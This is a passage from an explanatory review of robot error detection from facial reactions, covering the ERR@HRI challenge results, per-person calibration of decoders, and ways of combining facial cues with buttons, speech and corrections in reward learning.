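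When the researchers tested the detector on each of these people after training it only on the others, it detected every drop, with a typical delay of 3.25 seconds. They then tested it on five new people who taught the arm to sort pipes and joints into bins. Each person saw three errors, most of them unlike the dropped box, such as a pipe in the wrong bin or a failed grasp. The detector missed 4 of the 15 errors, and the typical delay rose to 5.98 seconds. It was slowest to detect failed grasps, which develop gradually.

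So the detector still worked, but less well. With only five people, the researchers can't tell how much of the decline came from the new task and how much from these particular faces. Other detectors have had similar trouble. Bremers and colleagues cite one that recognised a robot's conversational errors with up to 77 percent accuracy but that its developers found hard to transfer to new situations.

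### The 2026 ERR@HRI challenge

ERR@HRI is a competition in which teams build programs to detect robot errors from people's behaviour. The organisers score the programs on people whose recordings were not in the training data. For the 2026 edition, Parreira and colleagues released webcam video of 45 people from the Bystander Affect Detection dataset. Teams trained their programs on 36 of these people, and the organisers tested the programs on the other nine. A program had to decide whether each person was watching a video of a failure or a control video in which nothing went wrong.

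Because always answering "failure" is right about 87 percent of the time, the organisers ranked teams by *macro F1* instead of accuracy. For each answer, F1 combines the correct detections (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the misses (FN):

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for failures and controls. The test set has 283 recordings of people watching failures and 43 of people watching controls. A program that always outputs "failure" has an F1 of 566/(566 + 43) ≈ 0.93 for failures and 0 for controls, so its macro F1 is about 0.46. A program that randomly outputs "failure" 87 percent of the time scores about 0.50.

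The organisers' baseline, a version of BADNet, had a macro F1 of 0.502, with an F1 of 0.892 for failures and 0.113 for controls. These figures imply that it was effectively guessing, since it recognised only about 4 of the 43 control recordings and mistook about 24 failure recordings for controls. It was therefore right about 81 percent of the time, less often than a program that always answers "failure", although its macro F1 was higher.

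A second track used the Bad Idea recordings, in which viewers predicted how a video would end. Teams trained their programs on 23 people, and the organisers tested them on six. The measure was *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher score for "bad" to a randomly chosen recording of a viewer who expected a bad ending than to one of a viewer who expected a good ending. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect program gets 1.

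The baseline's AUC was 0.564, so it put about 56 percent of such pairs in the right order. If the 180 test recordings were independent, guessing would do at least this well about 7 percent of the time. Because the recordings came from only six people, luck is an even more plausible explanation.

Three teams submitted valid programs, and each beat the baseline in at least one track. The baselines were weak, so this alone is not much of an achievement. The organisers' paper gives neither the teams' scores nor their methods, although the organisers planned to invite the top three teams to publish papers (ERR@HRI, 2026). In an optional third track, teams could train a decoder on one dataset and test it on the other. The results would have shown how well a decoder works on a new task, but the paper reports no scores for this track.

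### The 2024 and 2025 challenges

The earlier challenges used conversations with robots, and the organisers released measurements of people's faces and voices instead of video. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used 89 sessions in which a robot coached 23 employees at their workplace. Teams had to detect when the robot made a mistake, when the person seemed awkward, and when either happened. The test set contained five people.

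Three teams submitted programs. *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data* (Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, 2024) describes one team's entries, and *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* (Pramanick and Rossi, 2024) is from the third-placed team. The table gives accuracy followed by macro F1. The first row is estimated from the share of test time that contained each problem.

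| Program | Robot mistake | Awkwardness | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "no" | 83%, 0.45 | 77%, 0.43 | 66%, 0.40 |
| Organisers' baseline | 71%, 0.54 | 73%, 0.57 | 68%, 0.42 |
| Janssens and colleagues, best entry | 80%, 0.52 | 77%, 0.50 | 69%, 0.54 |
| Pramanick and Rossi | 82%, 0.46 | 76%, 0.45 | 68%, 0.42 |

Both teams detected robot mistakes more accurately than the baseline, but their macro F1 was lower. Another of Janssens's entries reached 82 percent accuracy by predicting "no mistake" almost every time. Pramanick and Rossi's program scored a macro F1 of 0.57 for awkwardness on the people they used to compare versions of it, but only 0.45 on the five test people. A designer who repeatedly tunes a decoder on one small group can't expect the same score on another.

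The winning entry was *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, which combined several classifiers built with MiniRocket, a fast method for recognising patterns in measurements over time. It relied heavily on who spoke when, and posture data made it worse. The robot's mistakes included interrupting people and failing to answer them, which a program can detect from the timing of speech without interpreting anyone's reaction. The win is therefore weak evidence that programs can interpret strangers' facial expressions.

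For the second edition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) used about 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. They again tested on five new people. Their baseline had to find both errors in the robot's behaviour and moments when the person interrupted to correct it.

| Baseline's task | Share detected | False alarms | F1 |
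| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot errors | 40% | 163 | 0.24 |
| People's corrections | 29% | 97 | 0.13 |

If the test sessions were of average length, the 163 false alarms came to nearly one a minute. These results may slightly overstate the baseline's performance, because the organisers adjusted its threshold after seeing its test results. The same baseline was 97 percent accurate at detecting corrections when judged on separate three-second windows, but only about 3 percent of the training windows contained a correction. Two teams beat the baseline on both tasks. The paper was written before they described their methods and does not give their scores.

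### A camera under the chin

A different sensor might help a decoder read people it has not seen. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) had people wear a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, while a webcam filmed them from the front. The participants watched 30 videos, 20 of which showed a human or robot failure. The researchers analysed data from 25 of the 30 participants, excluding the others for reasons such as large earrings and badly adjusted cameras.

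Before the videos, each participant spent about five minutes copying facial movements in front of a phone that measured their face in three dimensions. A neural network learned from these recordings to convert the neckband's images into 52 measurements of the face and three of the head's rotation. The researchers compared these measurements with those that OpenFace, the program used in EMPATHIC, extracted from the webcam video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

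| Input | New people | Same person, after training on 5% of their data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neckband, converted to measurements | 65.8 | 84.7 |
| Webcam, converted to measurements | 60.6 | 78.8 |
| Neckband, raw images | 53.0 | Not tested |
| Webcam, raw images | 51.5 | Not tested |

About 58 percent of the frames came from videos without a failure, so always answering "no failure" would be right that often. On new people, the webcam measurements barely beat this, and both kinds of raw image did worse. The neckband beat the webcam by five points, but its accuracy varied by about six points between groups of test people, so that lead is uncertain. The test people were also not entirely new to the neckband system, because its conversion network had been trained on five minutes of their facial movements.

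Training a decoder on each person produced the high scores in the last column. This took only 5 percent of a person's data, or about 15 seconds of video, although the researchers used another 20 percent to choose the best version of each model. But they picked the training data at random from the same videos that supplied the test data, so a model could do well by learning how a person sat during each video, as BADNet might have done. Training on someone's reactions to some videos and testing on their reactions to others would show how much of the gain came from learning that person's reactions to failure.

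When the researchers trained the decoder on 45 percent of a person's data, the webcam measurements did about one point better than the neckband, so the neckband's advantage was greatest when there was little data from that person.

### What an average score hides

Suppose a decoder judges from a person's reaction whether an action was good or bad, and is right 66 percent of the time, about as often as the neckband was with new people. The arm could repeat the action nine times and go with the majority. If the decoder is equally accurate for everyone and its errors are independent, the probability that at least five of the nine answers are right is

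Σ C(9, *k*) · 0.66^*k* · 0.34^(9−*k*), from *k* = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.84.

Suppose the decoder is right 90 percent of the time for half the people and 42 percent of the time for the rest. The average is still 66 percent, but voting has a very different effect.

| Accuracy of the decoder for this person | One reaction | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 66% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
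| 90% | 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 42% | 42% | 31% | 5% |

After nine reactions, the average accuracy across the two groups is about 65 percent, so voting has not improved it. For people in the 42 percent group, collecting more reactions makes the arm's conclusion more likely to be wrong. EMPATHIC's way of combining reactions has the same weakness.

BADNet scored 86 percent on one of its four test people and averaged 56 percent on the other three, which suggests that scores can vary widely from person to person. A designer should therefore look at the score for each test person as well as the average.

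### Adapting the decoder to one person

A short calibration session can show whether a decoder works for someone. The arm performs ten actions already known to be good or bad, and the designer counts how many the decoder classifies correctly. The decoder would get at least seven right 99 percent of the time for people in the 90 percent group, but only 7 percent of the time for people in the 42 percent group. The arm can then ignore the faces of people for whom the decoder does badly.

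The designer can also retrain the decoder on the calibration recordings. This brought a modest gain in a small test by Stiber and colleagues. After they retrained their detector on one trial from each of their five new people, it detected errors in the remaining trials 0.74 seconds sooner.

A drawback of calibration is that the arm has to make mistakes on purpose. It can also go out of date. Pramanick and Rossi note that people become less expressive over long interactions with a robot, so a decoder trained on someone's first session may miss their later reactions.

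A simpler method is to compare each face with its own neutral expression. Suppose a program scores lowered brows from 0 to 5. One person's score is 1.2 at rest and 1.8 when annoyed, while another's is 0.1 at rest and 0.7 when annoyed. A decoder that counts any score above 1 as a frown would classify the first person as always frowning and the second as never frowning. Subtracting each person's resting score gives 0.6 for both frowns. The designer can also divide by how much the person's score usually varies, so that small movements count for more on a face that usually moves little.

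This needs no labels, but it doesn't establish what a movement means, so someone who smiles at mistakes will still be classified as pleased. Dividing by a very small variation also magnifies the software's tracking errors. The resting score has to come from a moment when the person is at rest and the camera can see their face. Stiber and colleagues found that when someone took a hand away from their face, the measurements jumped and set off a false alarm.

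The robot can learn what a movement means from occasional explicit labels. Suppose that across many people, smiles follow 40 percent of bad actions and 40 percent of good ones. The designer treats this as if the robot had already seen 10 actions of each kind, with 4 smiles each. Over the next few days, a new teacher presses "bad" ten times, smiling on eight of those occasions, and "good" ten times, smiling once. The robot's new estimates are

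P(smile | bad) = (4 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 0.60,

P(smile | good) = (4 + 1) / (10 + 10) = 0.25.

The robot now estimates that this teacher is 2.4 times as likely to smile after a bad action as after a good one, whereas before, a smile carried no information. If the robot gradually discounts old examples, it can also adapt as the teacher's behaviour changes. The main weakness is that people press buttons when they feel strongly, so the robot learns from their strong reactions and may misjudge mild ones.

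| Method | What the person has to do | What it corrects | What it doesn't correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short calibration | Watch a few good and bad actions | Reactions that mean something unusual | Changes after the session |
| Neutral-face comparison | Nothing, if the robot can find a moment of rest | Differences in resting face and size of movement | Differences in meaning |
| Occasional labels | Press a button now and then | Differences in meaning and changes over time | Errors made before enough labels arrive |

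The methods work well together. A robot could compare each person's face with their neutral expression from the first minute, use a short calibration to decide whether to trust the decoder, and then adjust the decoder with labels. None of these methods will help with someone whose face doesn't change when the robot makes a mistake.

### Which people a decoder serves worst

The clearest evidence that the detector works less well for some people than for others concerns how expressive they are. All 23 people in the study by Stiber and colleagues reported that the arm had made an error when it dropped the pasta, but two showed no visible reaction, and the detector missed the error both times. Two others reacted to almost everything the arm did, and the detector raised two false alarms per trial for them, compared with 0.61 for the rest. The researchers had left all four out of the training data.

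Bremers and colleagues recruited 109 people and excluded 55 of them for watching too few videos or for problems such as poor lighting and bad positioning. A home robot would have to work with whoever owns it, even in a badly lit room. The researchers also noticed that some people in the final dataset never reacted at all.

There is much less evidence about culture, age and disability. People in different countries differ in how intensely they express feelings, so a decoder with one threshold for everyone will probably miss more reactions in some countries than others. The training data could make this worse, because participants in the Bystander Affect Detection dataset had an average age of 28 and most were white. Bremers and colleagues warn developers about these imbalances.

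A decoder could misread people with some disabilities. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so someone who has it may be annoyed without visibly frowning, and a decoder could take their still face for approval. It might also mistake a head tremor for a shake of the head. These predictions are reasonable but untested, since none of the three challenge papers breaks down its results by disability, age or culture.

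Researchers sometimes lack the information to make such comparisons. Only 39 percent of the people who used the robotic crash cart gave Batra and colleagues complete demographic details, and those who did were aged 22 to 44.

The challenges' test groups of five to nine people are also too small. Suppose a decoder's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, and a designer compares four older people with five younger ones. Even if the decoder works equally well for both age groups, there is about a one in three chance that their average accuracies will differ by 10 points or more. With 50 people in each group, the chance is about one in a thousand.

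## Combining cues with buttons, speech and corrections

A decoder that reads strangers' faces correctly two times in three gives poor feedback on its own. The person at the sorting table can also press a button, say what went wrong or push the robot's arm towards the right bin. These explicit signals are more reliable than facial expressions but much less frequent. A designer can use implicit cues as feedback between explicit signals, use them to decide when to ask for an explicit signal, or combine both in a single estimate of reward.

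### Filling the gaps between button presses

In the simplest design, the robot uses the button when the person presses it and the decoded face when they don't. How much this helps depends on how much information the faces carry. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question whose two answers were equally likely. A signal that is right with probability *p* provides

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

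bits about whether an action was good. A button press that is right 95 percent of the time provides 0.71 bits, and a facial reading that is right 70 percent of the time provides 0.12. If the teacher presses a button after 10 of 100 actions, the presses provide 7.1 bits in total, and their face could provide 10.7 bits about the other 90 actions.

That figure is optimistic, because faces may be harder to read when people aren't pressing a button. If the decoder is right only 60 percent of the time between presses, the 90 readings provide 2.6 bits.

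To measure how informative those faces are, researchers need recordings of faces and explicit feedback from the same interaction. *REACT* provides two such datasets. In one, 72 people played Space Invaders beside a small humanoid robot called Nao and pressed keys to evaluate its help. This dataset contains about 864 minutes of recordings, with a log of the key presses and both players' moves. The other contains about 160 minutes of recordings from the 40 people who rated the robot photographer's actions afterwards. Researchers can use both datasets to count how often an expression accompanies a good or bad evaluation.

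The analysis published with the datasets tests whether people become less expressive over time, using the summed strength of all the action units as a rough measure of expressiveness. Nao's spaceship came over to the player's side three times in each of games 3 and 4, and once in each of games 5 and 6. Players were significantly more expressive during the visits in games 3 and 4 than during those in games 5 and 6. But everyone played the games in the same order, and in the last two games the robot came over only after clearing its own side, so its behaviour may explain the difference. Comparing visits within games 3 and 4 is fairer because the robot followed the same strategy in both, and players were more expressive during the first visit of game 3 than during the third visit of game 4.

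With the photographer, people's facial expressiveness fell slightly over the session's 24 actions, although it rose during the four actions before each photo. If people also press fewer buttons as a session goes on, the robot gets less of both kinds of feedback.

### Letting a reaction prompt a question

A robot can also treat a frown as a reason to ask for explicit feedback. Candon (2023) proposed this in *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents*. She later told Robohub that constant requests annoy people and distract them from the task, and that the robot needs feedback only at useful moments.

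In a 2025 study, Stiber and colleagues tested a spoken version of this idea with people who worked with a robot arm but did not teach it. Their system monitored people's faces for movements that suggested an error. It also used the language model GPT-4 to sort what they said into requests, error reports, answers to the robot, possible reactions to an error, and irrelevant talk. A vague remark such as "you missed it" counted as a possible reaction to an error.

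A possible reaction during or just after a movement of the arm led to the following steps:

1. The arm paused, and the robot asked a yes-or-no question about how the task was going. It never asked directly about errors, because the researchers did not want people to think it was error-prone.
2. If the person said something was wrong, the robot apologised and carried out a preprogrammed correction.
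3. If the person said all was well, the robot temporarily required stronger facial evidence before it would ask again. This threshold then gradually returned to normal.

People could also report an error at any time. Of the 28 participants, 14 used this system and 14 used one that responded only to spoken reports. Everyone built a bench with the arm and then told it how to pack boxes.

| Result | Assembly | Packing |
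| --- | --- | --- |
| Average delay, reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Average delay, cues and reports | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Delay for errors found through cues | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| Delay for errors the person reported to the same system | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |
| Share of detected errors found through cues | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Noticed errors detected, reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Noticed errors detected, cues and reports | 100% | 100% |

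The system with cues was significantly faster in both tasks. In assembly, it also detected errors significantly sooner through cues than through reports. In packing, detection took an average of 1.4 seconds longer through cues than through reports, but this difference could be chance (p = .17). Some cues were remarks, and faces alone accounted for about 23 percent of the detected errors in assembly and 46 percent in packing.

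If cues were no faster in packing, something else must explain why the system with cues was faster there. Stiber and colleagues suggest that people report errors sooner to a robot that asks how things are going. But the average delay for reports leaves out every error that the system flagged first, and those are probably the errors that people were slow to report. Suppose three people would report an error after 6, 10 and 14 seconds, and the system flags the third person's error after 11. The average delay falls from 10 seconds to 8, although nobody has reported an error any sooner. The evidence from assembly is also weaker than it appears, because the researchers give p = .038 for the faster reports, but the two-tailed test they describe would give about .07.

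For errors found through cues, the delay ends when the system flags a possible error, before the person has answered. This is the right measure if the aim is to stop the arm before it does damage. Learning from the error takes longer, because the robot needs the person's answer to confirm the mistake.

After the assembly task, participants rated the cue system's handling of errors higher (a median of 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5) and rated the robot a better teammate. One participant "wasn't planning on reporting" an error because they doubted that the robot could fix it. Another felt uncomfortable saying that the robot had done something wrong. A robot that waits for people like these to report errors would miss errors that their faces might reveal.

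### What a false alarm costs

The 2025 study does not report how often the robot stopped to ask when nothing was wrong. Stiber and colleagues say only that the questions helped to catch false alarms and that participants reacted well even when a question was unnecessary. Without a count, readers can't judge how much interruption the perfect detection rate required, because a robot that asked after every movement would also miss nothing.

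Stiber and colleagues did count false alarms for their earlier detector, which used only faces. With five new people, the detector averaged 0.40 false alarms per trial, or about one every four minutes. All of them occurred when people reacted to something else the robot did, such as placing an object correctly or succeeding after an earlier mistake. Checking whether the robot had moved would not remove these false alarms, so the newer system would have to catch them by asking its question.

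Even a well-designed robot will ask many unnecessary questions if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the sorting arm gets 5 percent of its actions wrong, and the person is three times as likely to frown after a mistake. A frown then raises the probability that the arm has made a mistake from 5 to about 14 percent. If an uncorrected mistake is ten times as bad as a question, and the answer always lets the robot fix the mistake, the arm should ask whenever that probability is above 10 percent. It should ask after the frown, although about six out of seven such questions will be unnecessary. If the person finds questions twice as annoying, the threshold rises to 20 percent and the arm should carry on without asking.

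The answers are also labels that could improve the decoder. Stiber and colleagues recommend using them this way, but their system used them only to adjust its threshold. Such labels would cover only the moments when the decoder had already detected a possible error, so it would not learn about errors that people watched with a calm face.

In a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should move around people, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback people volunteered was a better indicator of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested. This is only indirect evidence about a robot asking questions after someone frowns, but it suggests that a robot should not rely on its own questions alone.

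### Adding up the evidence

When a robot can't ask, it has to weigh the button against the face. The calculation is easiest with *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. If the signals make independent errors, Bayes' rule turns into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + Σ ln(likelihood ratio).

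Suppose the arm's last action is equally likely to have been good or bad, so its score starts at 0. The teacher presses "good", and presses are right 95 percent of the time, which adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The decoder, which is right 70 percent of the time, classifies the teacher's expression as "bad", which subtracts ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.

| Evidence | Log-odds | Belief that the action was good |
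| --- | --- | --- |
| "Good" press | 2.94 | 95% |
| Press and one contrary facial reading | 2.10 | 89% |
| Press and two contrary readings | 1.25 | 78% |
| Press and three contrary readings | 0.40 | 60% |
| Press and four contrary readings | −0.44 | 39% |

One contrary reading barely changes the arm's belief, but four outweigh the button. That is reasonable only if each reading is separate evidence, and usually it isn't, because a decoder can read the same expression many times. The earlier detector by Stiber and colleagues took a reading every third of a second, and people's reactions to the dropped pasta box lasted almost 12 seconds on average, or about 35 readings. If the arm counted every reading in full, the readings would outweigh the button in less than a second and a half.

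The sum wrongly assumes that errors in the readings are independent. Under that assumption, the probability that all three readings of a good action are wrongly "bad" is 0.30³, or about 3 percent. But if the teacher is squinting into the sun, all three readings are wrong for the same reason, and the probability is closer to 30 percent. If the second and third readings always repeat the first, they add no information, and the arm should still assign a probability of 89 percent to the button being right.

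Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each later reading has an 80 percent chance of repeating the first and is otherwise independent of it. If the action was bad, each later reading is also "bad" with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94. If the action was good, that probability is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86. Each later reading therefore subtracts ln(0.94/0.86) = 0.09 instead of 0.85. After three contrary readings, the probability that the action was good is 87 percent, compared with 60 percent if the arm treats the readings as independent.

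A designer can avoid most of this problem by treating a whole reaction, from the first movement to the return to a resting face, as one piece of evidence. This doesn't help if the decoder consistently misreads a teacher's face. The button and the face can also be wrong for the same reason. A teacher who misjudges which bin a can fell into may frown and press "bad", so the two signals together are weaker evidence than their sum implies.

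### Treating feedback as a choice

To include a push or a demonstration in the same sum, the robot needs to know how likely the person was to give it under each possible reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to work this out. They treat feedback as a choice among the things the person could have done, where each option stands for some robot behaviour. The better that behaviour is under reward function *R*, the more likely the person is to choose the option:

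P(choice | *R*) = exp(β · *R*(choice)) / Σ exp(β · *R*(option)).

The sum covers all the options, and β describes how reliably people choose the better ones. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best one.

| Feedback | The person's options | What the choice suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Different ways of doing the task | The demonstrated way is better than the others |
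| Physical correction | Pushing the arm in various directions, or leaving it alone | The corrected movement is better than the original |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or letting it continue | Stopping is better than continuing |
| Evaluation button | "Good" or "bad" | The robot's action is better or worse than the alternatives |

Every row gives a probability under the same reward functions, so the robot can multiply the probabilities. "Implicit" in the title refers to choices people make without necessarily meaning to teach, such as switching the robot off, and is not limited to social cues.

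A spontaneous frown doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because someone who frowns without thinking hasn't chosen the frown over other options to change what the arm does. The scheme would suit a frown better on Crivelli and Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, which holds that frowns serve to influence others. A designer doesn't have to settle whether the scheme fits, because a likelihood ratio measured from the teacher's own reactions can go into the same calculation.

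### Learning preferences while making pizza

Candon stopped relying on implicit feedback alone partly because players in the Space Invaders study sometimes reacted strongly to their own mishaps. She also told Robohub that people would abandon a household robot if they were still correcting the same mistake after three days. She hopes that combining implicit and explicit feedback will help robots learn faster. The first combined version took its implicit signal from people's actions in the task, which are easier to interpret than their faces.

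Candon and colleagues call the resulting method PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback). A robot arm hands ingredients to a person making a pizza. The robot knows the recipe but not the order in which the person wants the ingredients, or how many they want on the work surface at once. Eight weights describe these preferences. The main assumption is that the same weights apply to people's own actions and to what they want the robot to do. Someone who puts cheese on before sauce probably wants the robot to fetch the cheese first.

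PIE treats every piece of feedback as dividing the available actions into an accepted and a rejected group. A "good" press accepts the robot's action and rejects its alternatives, while a "bad" press does the reverse. When the person adds an ingredient, they accept that action and reject the other things they could have done. The probability of each piece of feedback is

Σ exp(β · reward) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β · reward) over all actions.

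PIE searches for the weights that make all the feedback together most probable.

Suppose the robot could fetch cheese, sauce or olives, and it fetches cheese. One set of weights gives cheese a reward of 1 and the others 0, and another does the same for sauce. With β = 1, a "good" press has a probability of 0.58 under the first set and 0.21 under the second, a ratio of 2.7 in favour of cheese. A "bad" press has probabilities of 0.42 and 0.79, a ratio of 1.9 in favour of sauce. The "bad" press carries less information because it doesn't show which alternative the person wanted. With β = 10, the ratio for a "good" press would be about 22,000, so a wrong value of β can make the robot far too certain.

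In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, PIE estimated the weights significantly more accurately from the person's actions and button feedback together than from either alone. The final error was 0.15 with both, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The simulated person was an ideal teacher who evaluated every robot action correctly and chose their own actions according to the formula. The estimates were less accurate when the robot had the wrong value of β for the person's actions.

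The researchers then recorded 21 people making three pizzas each with a real robot. Each participant chose a preference from a list, so the researchers knew the correct weights. They used a practice pizza to fit β for each person and each kind of feedback.

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buttons | 1.005 | 46.6% |
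| The person's own actions | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The error was lowest with both kinds of feedback, but the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The share of conflicting actions was also no lower with both kinds than with the person's own actions alone. The researchers calculated all the estimates afterwards, so nobody worked with a robot that used PIE to adapt to them.

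In July 2025 Candon planned to add facial reactions and gestures that summer, but the version published in March 2026 uses only actions and buttons. Her dissertation leaves open how to give more weight to trustworthy signals and resolve conflicts between them. In her example, a robot hands Alice a pizza topping, Alice smiles, Bob presses the "bad job" button, and Alice then looks sad. Adding up the log-odds would be wrong if Alice and Bob want different things, because their signals would then be evidence about two different reward functions. The robot could keep a separate estimate for each person, but it would still have to decide whose preference to follow.

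Implicit feedback can also teach a robot which differences between behaviours matter to people, while explicit feedback teaches it which behaviours they prefer. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), 25 people designed signals for a small wheeled robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. A network learned which differences mattered from the options people tried and ignored, so the implicit signal was again an action and not a facial expression. Another 42 people then ranked robot behaviours. The robot could learn their preferences from fewer rankings with the network's learned features than with features based only on the behaviours themselves.

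### Adding cues to corrections and demonstrations

A frown may show that something is wrong, but a push also shows what the teacher wants instead. Suppose the arm carries a can towards the general waste, and the teacher frowns and then pushes the arm towards the recycling bin. The push identifies the right destination, and because the frown began earlier, it may help the robot find when its movement started to go wrong.

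Pushing a robot arm to correct it can change the teacher's facial expression. People lower their brows when they concentrate, so a decoder might mistake the effort of pushing for disapproval of the corrected movement. The robot could disregard facial cues while its sensors detect a push, then use them again afterwards to judge whether the teacher is satisfied. Candon and colleagues suggest adding corrections and language to PIE, but they haven't tested either.

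Demonstrations show a robot what to do, but the robot may copy one part badly without detecting which one. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, dance teachers first demonstrated movements and then reacted as the robot performed them. The researchers analysed these reactions to study how a teacher and a robot use nonverbal signals to establish that they understand each other, but the robot didn't learn from them. A robot that did could ask the teacher to repeat only the limb movement that had made them frown.

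Most combinations of facial reactions with explicit feedback are still proposals or small trials.

| Combination | Tested with people? |
| --- | --- |
| Faces and remarks prompt a question, alongside spoken reports | Yes, live with 14 people, but only to detect and correct errors |
| A person's own actions and buttons | Yes, with 21 people, but the robot did not adapt during the session |
| Browsing choices and rankings | Yes, with 25 people browsing and 42 ranking |
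| Tone of voice and the words "yes" and "no" | Partly, using stored recordings of four teachers |
| Gaze and demonstrations | Partly, with real demonstrations but simulated tests of the learned reward |
| Facial expressions as the state and a button as the reward, to reduce presses | Yes, live with one trained user |
| Faces prompt a request for a button press | Proposed |
| Faces, buttons and a person's own actions in one estimate | Proposed |
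| Corrections or language added to PIE | Proposed |
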